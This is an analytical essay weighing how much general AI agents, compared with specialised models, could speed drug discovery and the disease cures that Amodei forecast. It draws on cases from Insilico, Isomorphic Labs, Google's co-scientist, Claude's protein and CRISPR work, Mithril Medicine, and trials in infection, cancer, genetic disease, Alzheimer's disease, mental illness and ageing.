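In early 2020, scientists at the British company BenevolentAI used its software to look for existing drugs that might treat Covid-19, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials later found that it reduced deaths, and the FDA approved it for some hospital patients in 2022. That approval was AI's first success if finding a new use for an existing drug counts.

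Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is harder to classify. Kazimi's company, Nimbus, discovered it with software from Schrödinger that mostly calculates the physical forces between a molecule and a protein, then sold the drug to the Japanese drug maker Takeda. In December 2025 Takeda reported success in two phase 3 trials, which puts zasocitinib well ahead of rentosertib. Some people call it an AI drug, while others see a modern form of the computer-aided design that chemists have used since the 1980s. Insilico claims only the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by *generative* AI, which produces new designs.

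Companies raising money also have a reason to apply the label too broadly. Almost every new drug now involves machine learning somewhere, so it is more informative to say which step the AI did. AI suggested both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, but only the disease to treat for baricitinib.

### Success rates by phase

The best-known count of these drugs' trial results is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 had succeeded (88 percent), as had four of the ten that had completed phase 2 (40 percent). The trade association's average success rates for all drugs are 52 percent in phase 1 and 29 percent in phase 2.

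The phase 1 result is hard to explain by luck. If each molecule had a 52 percent chance of success, 21 or more successes out of 24 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The evidence of improvement in phase 2 is still very weak, because ten ordinary drugs would produce at least four successes about a third of the time. This pattern fits the abilities of specialised models, which can predict toxicity but not whether a target is the right one, and the choice of target matters most in phase 2.

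Even the phase 1 figure may overstate AI's advantage. Many of the molecules acted on targets that chemists already knew well, which makes bad surprises less likely. The two counts may also define success slightly differently. If both AI rates held and later stages stayed average, about 18 of every hundred candidates would reach the market instead of eight. That would be a large gain for the industry, though only slightly more than the doubling Narasimhan already hopes for.

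Newer results are inconclusive. In 2025 the drug company Recursion dropped its most advanced candidate after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. Recursion had found the drug by using AI to compare images of cells. Tech Brew (2025) quoted Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, as saying it was too early to tell, because the first wave of AI-designed drugs was only then entering early trials.

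### Isomorphic Labs

The largest investment in specialised models has produced no data from human trials. Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021, raised $5 billion in November 2026, bringing its total to $7.7 billion over three rounds, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have an AI-designed drug in trials by the end of that year.

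AlphaFold 3 can show where a molecule might attach to a protein, and Isomorphic's software, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly it will hold on. A chemist with a thousand possible designs and the money to make fifty could use the estimates to choose which fifty to make. A general agent could run the software, but it could not replace these predictions by reasoning about chemistry.

Drug companies have paid for access, but cautiously. 王 reports that in 2024 Eli Lilly and Novartis together paid $82.5 million up front and promised up to $2.9 billion more if projects reach agreed goals, so less than 3 percent of the possible total was certain. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reports positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology. These are encouraging but weak evidence of how patients will respond, because animal tests predict human results poorly.

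The company combines its models with its own agents, which it describes as reasoning over complex biological systems, and it is recruiting partners to study how diseases work. It therefore isn't a pure test of specialised tools either. Even when a program can design an excellent molecule, a person or another system still has to decide which protein the molecule should block.

### Google's AI co-scientist

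General models should have the advantage in deciding what to look for, and Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, was an early attempt to show this. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Some copies of Google's Gemini model then propose hypotheses from the literature, others criticise them, and others run a tournament, comparing hypotheses in pairs and rating them as chess players are rated. The system combines and revises the best hypotheses and runs the tournament again.

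José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested the co-scientist on a question whose answer they had found but not yet published. They study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting viruses, and wanted to know how one family of them had reached so many species. After about a decade of work, they found that these pieces of DNA build their own shells but take tails from many different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

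This is impressive evidence of breadth. No specialised model existed for such a question, and nobody could have put it to a program like AlphaFold. However, *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the team's earlier papers already contained much of the groundwork, and Penadés said that the pieces were public and the system had put them together. The scientists had also done the hard work of finding a question with a good answer. Their decade of work included all the experiments that showed the answer was true, and the co-scientist did not have to do those.

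The system also suggested three types of drug that might reduce liver scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested them on miniature livers grown from human cells, and two of the three worked, but neither of the two drugs he had chosen himself did. Five tests are far too few to compare the system's choices with a scientist's. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected that the successful drugs were already known to reduce scarring.

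In both cases people set the question and ran the experiments, so the co-scientist worked on its own only for the few days of reasoning in between. A patient scientist could have directed each round of criticism herself through a chatbot.

### The search for a CRISPR-like system

An agent's independence matters more when there is too much material for one person to supervise. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR. That is about 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year at the same speed.

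Specialised software can do some of this work, though. In 2023 Feng Zhang's group at the Broad Institute, which had helped turn CRISPR into a gene editor, published an algorithm that sorted billions of proteins into families of similar ones. The group used it to find 188 previously unknown groups of genes linked to CRISPR. People had to tell the algorithm what to look for and then study the results. An agent could, in principle, investigate something strange that nobody had told it to look for, as somebody needed to do with the repeats in *E. coli*.

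It is disputed whether the Claude agents did this. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

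If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search shows what many copies can do under direction, but it is much weaker evidence of their ability to choose a direction. If Anthropic's staff gave little guidance, the agents reached a result that experts also considered worth pursuing, although the experts reached it without 950 agents. A full record of the instructions and each agent's steps would help outsiders decide between these accounts.

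The system's function was still unknown in early October, so the discovery was at roughly the same stage as CRISPR in 1987. However, biologists can now study a new enzyme far faster than they could then.

### Mithril Medicine

The closest case to a general agent running a drug company involved a good deal of human direction. Cody Tranbarger founded Mithril Medicine in 2025 and remained its only full-time employee. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that he set the research direction, made the plans and judged the results, while 11 outside laboratories did the experiments. Claude helped plan experiments, organised data and contracts, tracked progress and drafted emails. A venture capital firm supplied the money, and part-time scientific advisers helped.

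Mithril works on two rare inherited diseases in which muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them. Its treatment is an antibody with two different arms, one to bind the muscle cell and one to bind the surrounding tissue, linking the two. The general idea predates the company. In 2017, Markus Rüegg of the University of Basel and colleagues gave mice with one of the diseases the genes to make linking proteins, and showed that these proteins could restore muscle function.

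Mithril went from its own concept to the first mouse results in under 18 months. Mice given the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one in the highest-dose group. If that group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the treatment's favour about one time in seven. The strength results are more persuasive than the survival results, but neither shows that the antibody will help children.

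Anthropic bought Mithril in July 2026 and took over both projects. According to The Decoder, it chose to work on diseases that drug makers consider unprofitable, partly to gain first-hand experience for improving its models. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that the company has also set up a biology laboratory. If all goes well, the more advanced Mithril project could be ready for human trials at the end of 2028. At average speed, it would then reach patients in mid-2039, though trials for rare diseases are often smaller and faster.

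Mithril benefited from Claude's breadth, because a program that designs molecules could not have read contracts and pressed 11 laboratories for data. But a few capable employees could have done the same work. Claude probably lowered the project's cost more than it improved the science, and for a disease with very few patients, cost may decide whether anyone attempts a treatment. The case provides less evidence about autonomy, because Tranbarger made the most important decisions.

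### Molecules and paperwork

Mithril is one part of a larger programme. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (27 October 2026) describes research partnerships with six organisations and acknowledges that Claude will have to improve to realise AI's potential in medicine. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* covers the results partner by partner.

The most autonomous project was at Divergence Labs, which is developing a food allergy drug meant to pull an antibody called IgE off immune cells. Claude turned this goal into a detailed design and then, almost without help, produced about 35,000 candidate antibodies in a month. Early screening found 20 that removed IgE from the cells, three of them better than the standard drug. Specialised software can also generate thousands of antibodies once an expert has set it up, but here Claude worked out the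 set-up from the medical goal.

At BigHat Biosciences, researchers made and tested about 1,010 antibody variants in ten weeks. The best bound their target more than ten times as tightly as the original antibodies. Halfway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed both the measures of success and the experiments. This is perhaps the clearest advantage of a general model in any of these projects, because an ordinary optimisation program keeps improving whatever score it is given, even if that score is a poor measure of success. But the researchers took part in the change, so it is unclear how much of it was Claude's idea.

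Claude has also competed directly with specialists. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that its models designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 percent of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories did the testing, which makes the result more credible than if Anthropic had done it. Six of the targets came from earlier design contests. For four of those, Claude had access to the contest entries but was told not to start from them, according to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*.

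Protein designers normally use one specialised model to design a shape, another to choose amino acids that will fold into it, and AlphaFold or something similar to check the result. An agent that runs such a project from start to finish mostly chooses and operates these models. If it gets twice as many working designs from them as people do, its judgement is valuable, but it could do little without the models. Anthropic itself points out that finding a molecule that binds tightly to its target is only the first step towards a drug.

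Secondhand accounts tend to exaggerate such results. The biotechnology company Generate Biomedicines used Claude to redesign part of the genetic instructions for a CAR-T therapy, and one design made immune cells produce about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise a tumour. *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) described this as a tenfold boost in the cells' activity. The cells did kill tumour cells more efficiently in the laboratory, but not necessarily ten times more efficiently.

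The most precisely measured gain was in checking manufacturing records, not in discovery. Enveda, a company that looks for medicines in plants and other natural sources, has to review long records of how each batch of a drug was made. In a test on four records with 1,061 pages, Claude flagged all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and, in one run, seven that they had missed. Using Claude cut review time by 89 percent, from 25.9 hours to 2.8, including the time people spent checking its work.

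Enveda's manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75 percent of their time on documents. If Claude sped up all of that work as much as it did in the test, Amdahl's law implies that they could do about three times as much work overall. Claude also drafted in four hours a regulatory document that usually takes people about three months. Even if the whole company had been waiting for that document, the time saved would be only about 2 percent of the ten and a half years that trials and review take.

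Checking manufacturing records benefits from broad abilities but needs hardly any autonomy. The records vary too much for a simple program that looks for missing signatures or impossible numbers. Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026) reports that human quality reviewers still have work to do whenever the software flags a problem. Enveda's result fits well with Anthropic's argument, reported by Fortune in February, that agents may matter more in the unglamorous work between discoveries than in the discoveries themselves.

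### Comparing projects of the same age

A drug developed with specialised models has reached phase 3, and one developed with general agents has reached tests in mice, but the specialised models had a head start of about six years. No agent-led project that began in 2025 could have reached phase 3 by 2026, however good the agent was. It is fairer to compare the projects at the same age. After 18 months, Insilico had chosen a candidate for formal safety tests and Mithril had its first results in mice. Mithril was, if anything, slightly behind, though it had only one full-time employee while Insilico had a whole company's staff.

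Nearly all of the evidence comes from organisations with something to sell. Insilico's scientists helped write the paper on rentosertib, although it was peer reviewed, and most of Anthropic's figures come from Anthropic and its partners. Companies also tend to publicise their successes. Jayatunga and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting failures too, but no one has yet done the same for agents.

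The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to separate, since Isomorphic has added agents to its models and Claude designs proteins with the help of specialised software. No controlled experiment has yet measured what agents add to specialised tools. A drug company could give ten teams specialised tools and a chatbot that only answers questions, give ten similar teams the same tools and an agent free to run them, and assign all twenty the same targets. Within a year or so, the company would know how much the agent's autonomy had added, at least in the stages before human trials.

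## The promised benefits one by one

Until someone runs an experiment like that, the best way to estimate what agents would add is to look at what is delaying each promised cure. The obstacles vary widely by disease. Doctors can tell within about a week whether an antibiotic has cured an infection, but Alzheimer's disease builds up in the brain for some twenty years before anyone notices it.

### Infectious disease

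Amodei predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections. Gonorrhoea is a hard case, because the bacterium has evolved resistance to almost every antibiotic used against it. Researchers have tried several kinds of AI on it.

In August 2025, James Collins's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using generative models to design more than 36 million possible compounds against gonorrhoea and MRSA, a drug-resistant staph infection. The team made 24 compounds. Seven worked against bacteria in the laboratory, and the best two also reduced infections in mice. A group at Harvard's Wyss Institute combined machine learning with conventional screening. *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea* (Nahas, 2026) reports that the group used its model to search 6 million molecules. *Going after gonorrhea with artificial intelligence* (Breindl,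 2026) reports that some of the group's compounds worked in mice and in the chip, a small device lined with human cells. In both projects, scientists chose the bacterium, searched for compounds with specialised tools and ran the tests. A general agent would have added little, because people had already defined the search so clearly.

Zoliflodacin, a drug that is much further along, shows what happens after the search. Chemists at AstraZeneca developed it by conventional methods, and it won American approval in December 2025. European regulators have now agreed to review it, according to GARDP's *Zoliflodacin accepted for review by EMA as potential new gonorrhoea treatment* (2026). GARDP, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, ran the phase 3 trial because new antibiotics earn too little to attract most companies. The drug cured about 91 percent of genital gonorrhoea infections, compared with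 96 percent for the standard treatment, which was close enough to count as a success.

That trial ran from 2019 to 2023 because GARDP had to find willing patients at clinics in five countries, partly during a pandemic. The disease itself allowed a shorter trial, since only 930 patients were needed, doctors could check each one after about a week, and the world has some 82 million new cases of gonorrhoea a year. A general agent might have helped with the recruiting and paperwork, but it could not have supplied the money or the clinics.

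AI might also help doctors keep up with resistant bacteria by designing a new treatment for each patient. In October 2026 the company Radical Numerics said that a patient with a drug-resistant *E. coli* infection had received phages (viruses that kill bacteria) designed by its model Omnii-1. EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) notes that the phages killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory but that the company has not said whether the patient got better. If such treatments work, regulators will have to decide whether to approve the design method, since nobody can run a large trial of a virus made for one person.

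Some uncertainty about resistance will remain no matter how good the drug designs are. Laboratory tests give some indication of how easily a bacterium can evolve to survive a drug, but doctors learn how fast resistance spreads only after many patients have taken the drug.

### Hepatitis C and the delivery of cures

Some infections already have a cure. One is hepatitis C, a virus that slowly destroys the liver. Since 2014, doctors have had pills that cure about 95 percent of the people who take them, usually in 8 to 12 weeks. But Demsas cites reports that about two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment.

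If a third of patients get the pills and 95 percent of those recover, the pills cure about 32 of every 100 people with the disease. A perfect drug given to the same third would cure about 33, so better drug discovery could add almost nothing here. Giving the existing pills to two-thirds of patients would cure about 63.

Many patients go untreated because they don't know they are infected, since the virus can cause no symptoms for decades. Others have no regular doctor, or have an insurer that refuses to pay for the pills, which originally cost $84,000 a course in the United States. Egypt, which once had one of the highest infection rates in the world, solved most of these problems without AI. Its government bought cheap generic pills and offered every adult a test. By 2023, according to the World Health Organization, Egypt had diagnosed 87 percent of infected people and treated 93 percent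 of those diagnosed, or 81 percent of everyone infected.

Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also points out that a better product can be easier to deliver, as a one-dose malaria vaccine would be. A finger-prick test for hepatitis C, which the FDA authorised in 2024, offers some support for this. It detects the virus in about an hour, so a clinic can diagnose a patient and start treatment in one visit.

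An agent could search hospital records for people who tested positive and never came back, contact them and fill in their insurance forms. That would be worth doing, although a simple database query can already find most of these people. Egypt's example suggests that cheap pills and a determined government matter far more than such an agent would.

### Cancer

Amodei extrapolates from a 2 percent yearly fall in cancer death rates, which seems too high for the United States over the long run. The American Cancer Society reports that the American death rate fell by 34 percent between 1991 and 2022, an average of only 1.3 percent a year, though it fell faster in some recent years. At 1.3 percent a year, the death rate after a century would still be about 26 percent of today's, and the 95 percent fall he predicts would take more than 220 years. New cases have fallen much less than deaths, and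 among American women they have been rising slightly.

The causes of the trend are a bigger problem for the extrapolation. Katrina Goddard of the US National Cancer Institute and her colleagues estimated in 2024 that Americans had avoided 5.9 million deaths from five common cancers since 1975. Prevention and screening accounted for 80 percent of these, and the decline in smoking alone for more than half. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 11 percent do now, so most of that gain can't happen again. To continue the trend for another century, medicine would have to find equally large new sources of progress. AI may provide them, but the past trend is not evidence that it will.

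Specialised AI has its best evidence from large trials in screening. In MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. The software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI had 44 percent less reading to do and detected 29 percent more cancers.

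The often-quoted 12 percent fall in cancers found between screenings is much less certain. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women compared with 93. The margin of error runs from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, and it did. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a real fall of 12 percent, researchers would need about 590,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as this trial had.

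There is stronger evidence that the software helps to find tumours. Gommers and colleagues report that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, with no increase in false alarms. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a panel of experts adds that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. The panel is probably right, but tumours that would never have harmed anyone are often small too. Only a comparison of deaths with and without AI screening could settle the matter, and that would take many more years.

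Even perfect software for reading scans can't help people who don't get scanned. Demsas cites a survey in which about a quarter of American adults were behind on the screening doctors recommend for breast, cervical and colorectal cancer.

The most promising new treatment that involves AI is a personalised vaccine from Moderna and Merck, called intismeran. After surgeons remove a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), a laboratory sequences the tumour's DNA. An algorithm then selects up to 34 mutated proteins that the patient's immune system is most likely to attack, and Moderna makes an mRNA vaccine that encodes them. Amodei predicted that AI would make treatments adapted to each tumour affordable on a large scale. The AI that adapts this vaccine is a specialised tool, very different from a virtual biologist. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Machine Learning–Designed Individualized Neoantigen Therapy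 Improves Recurrence-Free Survival in Resected Melanoma* (2026) quotes the scientific report, which calls it a "deterministic machine learning bioinformatic algorithm".

*Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%* (Steinzor, 2026) describes the results, which came out in October 2026. The trial gave 1,137 patients an existing immunotherapy with either the vaccine or a placebo. After two years, 82 percent of the vaccinated patients were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70 percent of those given the placebo, so the vaccine prevented recurrence or death in about one patient in eight over that period. The benefit is substantial but much smaller than imatinib's. Steinzor also reports analysts' warnings that giving immunotherapy before surgery might work about as well for less money, and that the vaccine may not do as well against other cancers.

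The two groups did equally well for the first six months, while patients were still receiving their doses, and then the vaccinated patients did better. Doctors don't yet know whether the vaccinated patients will live longer. An earlier trial found a 49 percent lower risk of recurrence or death over a median follow-up of 60.3 months (Merck, 2026). Moderna gave the vaccine to its first patient in 2017, so it has been in trials for almost as long as the decade in Amodei's forecast, and the algorithm's part of the work takes very little of that time.

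A general agent could help more with the variety of cancers. Transformer points out that cancer is more than 200 diseases, and many of them are too rare to have more than a few experts. An agent could read everything about an unusual tumour, compare it with others and suggest a combination of drugs that no specialist had considered. Doctors would then have to try the combination and wait for the results. The agent would probably make less difference for common cancers, where many people already work on each idea.

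### Genetic disease

One infant's treatment has already shown how much faster drug development can be. KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and kills about half the babies who have it. Doctors there identified his mutations and worked with several companies to make a gene editor that would correct a single letter of his DNA. They tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, and the FDA allowed its use after about a week. KJ received the first of three doses in February 2025, roughly six months after the work began. He could then eat more protein and needed half as much medicine to control his ammonia. The doctors thought a liver biopsy would be unsafe, so they don't know how many of his liver cells they corrected.

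Six months is well within Amodei's allowance of one year per drug, and the doctors achieved it without powerful AI. They could move quickly because they knew the exact cause of the disease and because waiting was so dangerous that a trial in other patients made no sense. They were also lucky that the target was the liver, where the fatty particles that carried the editor naturally collect. Getting an editor into most cells of the brain or muscles is much harder, and this is the main scientific obstacle to treating many other genetic diseases.

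Specialised tools help identify harmful mutations and design ways to deliver genes. Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, released in 2023, estimated whether each of 71 million possible single-letter genetic changes that alter a protein is likely to cause disease. It classified 89 percent of them with fair confidence, while human experts had confirmed the effects of only about 0.1 percent. Dyno Therapeutics uses machine learning to design virus shells that could carry genes into organs other than the liver. Its chief executive, Eric Kelsic, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer by itself but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

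General agents may have more to offer here than for any other physical disease on the list, because genetic medicine consists of thousands of small projects. Suppose one customised editor takes ten person-years of expert work, including safety checks and paperwork. Treating 1,000 children a year would then take 10,000 experts, or 1,000 if agents did nine-tenths of the work. The projects are similar enough for an agent to learn from each one, but a fixed program would often fail because of the differences between them.

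US regulators are moving to make customised therapies easier to approve. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders described a "plausible mechanism" pathway, under which success in several patients with different mutations could support approval of a customised therapy. Without a pathway like this, each child's treatment would count as a new drug.

Amodei expects embryo screening to prevent most genetic disease, but it works only for parents who conceive through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which accounts for about 2.6 percent of births in the United States. Even a flawless test would therefore miss nearly all affected children unless far more couples chose IVF, which is expensive and unpleasant. Many couples also have no reason to suspect they carry a harmful gene.

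The long-term safety of gene editing will also take time to establish. A gene editor may cut or change DNA in the wrong place, and a resulting cancer could take years to appear. The FDA recommends following patients for up to 15 years after gene editing, which is longer than the decade in which the century of progress is forecast to happen.

### Alzheimer's disease

Amodei thinks AI could make Alzheimer's disease preventable, perhaps by fairly simple means, once better measurements reveal its cause. The available drugs are far from achieving that. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears amyloid protein from the brain, slowed patients' decline by 27 percent in a trial with 1,795 people. After 18 months, the treated patients were better off by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, a difference many families would not notice. About one in eight treated patients had brain swelling, usually without symptoms.

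Measurement of Alzheimer's disease has improved more than treatment. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose it. In a study of 499 people with memory problems, about 92 percent of positive results and 97 percent of negative results agreed with a brain scan or spinal fluid test, but just under a fifth of patients got no clear answer. Researchers can now find suitable patients for trials far more cheaply. Specialised AI also makes the existing drugs safer by helping radiologists detect brain swelling, a side effect, on scans. In one study, the software raised the share of cases they caught from 71 to 87 percent.

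But markers of Alzheimer's disease can mislead, as bone density did with fluoride. Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, on 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's disease, partly because patients who took such drugs for diabetes seemed to develop dementia less often. In November 2025 the company reported that the drug had improved markers of the disease but had not slowed patients' decline. An AI that judged the drug by those markers would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

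A finding from Wales partly supports Amodei's hope for a simple intervention. In 2013 the Welsh health service offered a shingles vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933 but not to those even slightly older. Pascal Geldsetzer of Stanford University and his colleagues realised that this rule had created something close to a randomised trial. In 2025 they reported that vaccination had lowered the chance of a dementia diagnosis over seven years by about a fifth. They used existing records from more than 280,000 people and fairly ordinary statistics.

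General agents could be very good at this kind of discovery. Health systems all over the world have rules with arbitrary dates and age limits, but a specialised model can't search for them without being told where to look. A thousand general agents could search for such rules and test the effects of each. They would need broad knowledge of medicine, law and statistics, and enough autonomy to pursue odd leads. They would also need access to patient records, which only governments and hospitals can give. These records already cover many years of patients' lives, so researchers would avoid much of the usual wait.

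Proving that a new drug prevents the disease will still be slow. In one current trial, AHEAD 3-45, doctors are giving lecanemab for about four years to people who have amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. If a drug has to start working twenty years before symptoms, four years may not be long enough to see its full effect.

### Mental illness

Researchers in psychiatry can often get their results sooner. In one trial of Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug the FDA approved in September 2024, 252 patients took either the drug or a placebo for five weeks. Symptom scores fell by 21 points on the standard scale with the drug and by 12 with the placebo. A trial needs only about 40 patients in each group to detect an effect of this size. Long trials therefore can't explain why psychiatry has had so few new kinds of medicine.

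Cobenfy's history is a good example of Amodei's claim that better thinking could bring discoveries forward. The drug combines two older ones. In the 1990s, researchers at Eli Lilly found that xanomeline reduced psychotic symptoms in people with Alzheimer's disease, but its side effects on the gut were too unpleasant. Karuna, a company founded in 2009, solved this by adding trospium, a bladder drug that blocks xanomeline's effects in the body but hardly enters the brain. A general model that knew both drugs might have suggested the pair a decade earlier, and a scientist would only have had to ask it a question. Karuna and its successors then took 15 years to get from the idea to approval.

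Better thinking is less useful when researchers can't tell which ideas are right. Doctors diagnose schizophrenia and depression from what patients say and do, because no blood test or scan can confirm either illness. Mice don't get schizophrenia, and people with the same diagnosis may have different disorders. AbbVie paid $8.7 billion for a company whose main asset, emraclidine, acted on one of the same brain receptors as Cobenfy. In November 2024, AbbVie announced that the drug had failed two trials. In one trial, patients improved by 13.5 points on placebo and by 14.7 or 16.5 on emraclidine, depending on the dose.

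Specialised prediction tools have had the same difficulty. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Adam Chekroud of Yale University and his colleagues trained models to predict which patients would benefit from antipsychotic drugs. The models predicted well within the trial that supplied their training data, but no better than chance in other trials. A more capable model trained on the same symptom scores would probably also predict poorly in other trials, because the scores leave out whatever makes the patients different.

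AI can also treat some patients directly, and Amodei expects an "AI coach" to do so. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a language model they had trained on example conversations written by experts. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to use it for four weeks or join a waiting list. Depressed users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent. The comparison probably overstates the chatbot's effect, because people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment. Staff also monitored the conversations for danger. This is one of the few benefits on the list that needs no laboratory. It depends on a general model's command of language but requires very little autonomy, and most people would not want a therapy chatbot to choose its own goals.

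A general agent could contribute most by helping to discover what the illnesses are. It might connect genetic studies, brain recordings and patients' histories, then propose new measurements. Amodei hopes that ideas from AI research itself will help explain the brain. Those would be major discoveries, and nobody knows how many rounds of experiments they would take.

Even perfect embryo screening would prevent hardly any cases of schizophrenia in the first decade after powerful AI arrives, because the illness usually begins in the late teens or twenties. A child whose parents chose the embryo on the day the AI arrived would be only about nine years old when the decade ended. Amodei thinks embryo screening could prevent most mental illness, but he does not mention this delay.

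### A doubled lifespan

The prediction that people will live to about 150 is the most radical on the list and has the weakest argument behind it. Amodei admits that the first doubling of life expectancy came mostly from preventing early deaths. American life expectancy at birth rose from 47 years in 1900 to 77 in 2000, but a person who had already reached 65 could expect to live only about six years longer in 2000 than in 1900, to about 83 instead of 77.

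Preventing early deaths can't produce another doubling, because too few are left, and curing the diseases of old age can't either. In adults, the risk of dying in a given year doubles about every eight years of age. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give a 70-year-old the risk of a 62-year-old and lengthen the average life by about eight years. Raising the average from 80 to 150 this way would take almost nine halvings, which is a cut of about 430-fold. If all the other cures on Amodei's list eliminated nine-tenths of deaths at every age, people would live to about 107.

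The alternative is to slow ageing itself, so that the risk of death doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. Nobody knows how to do this in people. Amodei points out that drugs have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent and that some turtles live for 200 years, which suggests that slower ageing is biologically possible. But even the best result in rats is only half the increase he predicts for people, and treatments often extend life less in long-lived animals than in short-lived ones. Marcus dismisses the prediction as deluded. That is harsher than the evidence warrants if the prediction is about what is possible, but there is very little evidence that it will come true in the next 5 to 10 years.

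Amodei guesses that the most important thing missing is a reliable marker of ageing, one that treatments can improve only by slowing ageing itself. Scientists already use machine learning to estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA, but these "clocks" can disagree. In a trial called CALERIE, 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. One clock indicated that the dieters were ageing 2 to 3 percent more slowly, while two others showed no clear change. An AI could easily design a clock that better predicts who will die soon, but somebody would still have to treat people and wait to learn whether changing their clock readings changes when they die.

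Specialised models have also produced possible treatments. In August 2025 OpenAI and the start-up Retro Biosciences reported that they had used GPT-4b micro, a small language model built for protein engineering, to redesign two of the proteins that can return adult cells to a youthful state. In laboratory dishes, the new versions switched on the markers of this change more than 50 times as strongly as the originals, which is an impressive result. But proteins that make cells younger can also make them cancerous, and nobody has yet used them to lengthen a human life.

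A trial could find evidence of slower ageing within five years, long before anyone turned 150. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing in people who began taking it at 75, when about 3.5 percent die each year. Over the next five years, the treated group's death rate would average only about 10 percent below the untreated group's. A trial could detect that difference with roughly 14,000 people. Such a trial would be large but feasible, and it would fit into Amodei's decade if the drug existed within the first few years, though there would be no time to try again if it failed.

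The case for needing something like powerful AI is stronger for this benefit than for any other on the list. Scientists don't have a target, a trusted marker or a treatment that clearly works, so they can't yet define the task for a specialised tool. They might find all three without agents, but very probably not within ten years.

### Where a general agent would matter

The table rates how much a general agent would add to what scientists could do with specialised tools and a question-answering chatbot. "Necessary" means the benefit is very unlikely to arrive within the decade without agents, "helpful" means agents could bring it noticeably closer, and "marginal" means other things matter far more. These ratings are inferences from the cases above. No study has measured them, and a few good experiments could overturn most of them.

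| Benefit | Main limit | General agent | Evidence that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatments for infections | Slow enrolment, weak sales and resistance | Marginal | Agents that cut the time to run an antibiotic trial from years to months |
| Delivery of existing cures, such as hepatitis C pills | Testing, price and access to doctors | Marginal | A randomised trial in which agents greatly raise the share of patients treated |
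| Cancer | The variety of tumours, and years of waiting for recurrences and deaths | Helpful | Up: agents that repeatedly find drugs as strong as imatinib. Down: specialised models that do so first |
| Genetic disease | Getting editors into organs other than the liver, and the labour each patient requires | Helpful | Down: a standard procedure that lets small teams make editors without agents |
| Alzheimer's disease | Unknown causes and a very slow course | Helpful | Up: agents that find a cause people had missed, and a trial that confirms it |
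| Mental illness | No objective test for most disorders | Helpful | Down: new brain measurements that let specialised models predict who will respond in new trials |
| Doubled lifespan | No known way to slow human ageing, and no trusted marker of it | Necessary, if it is possible at all within the decade | Down: an existing drug that clearly slows ageing in a large human trial |

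## The case for building general agents for the sake of cures

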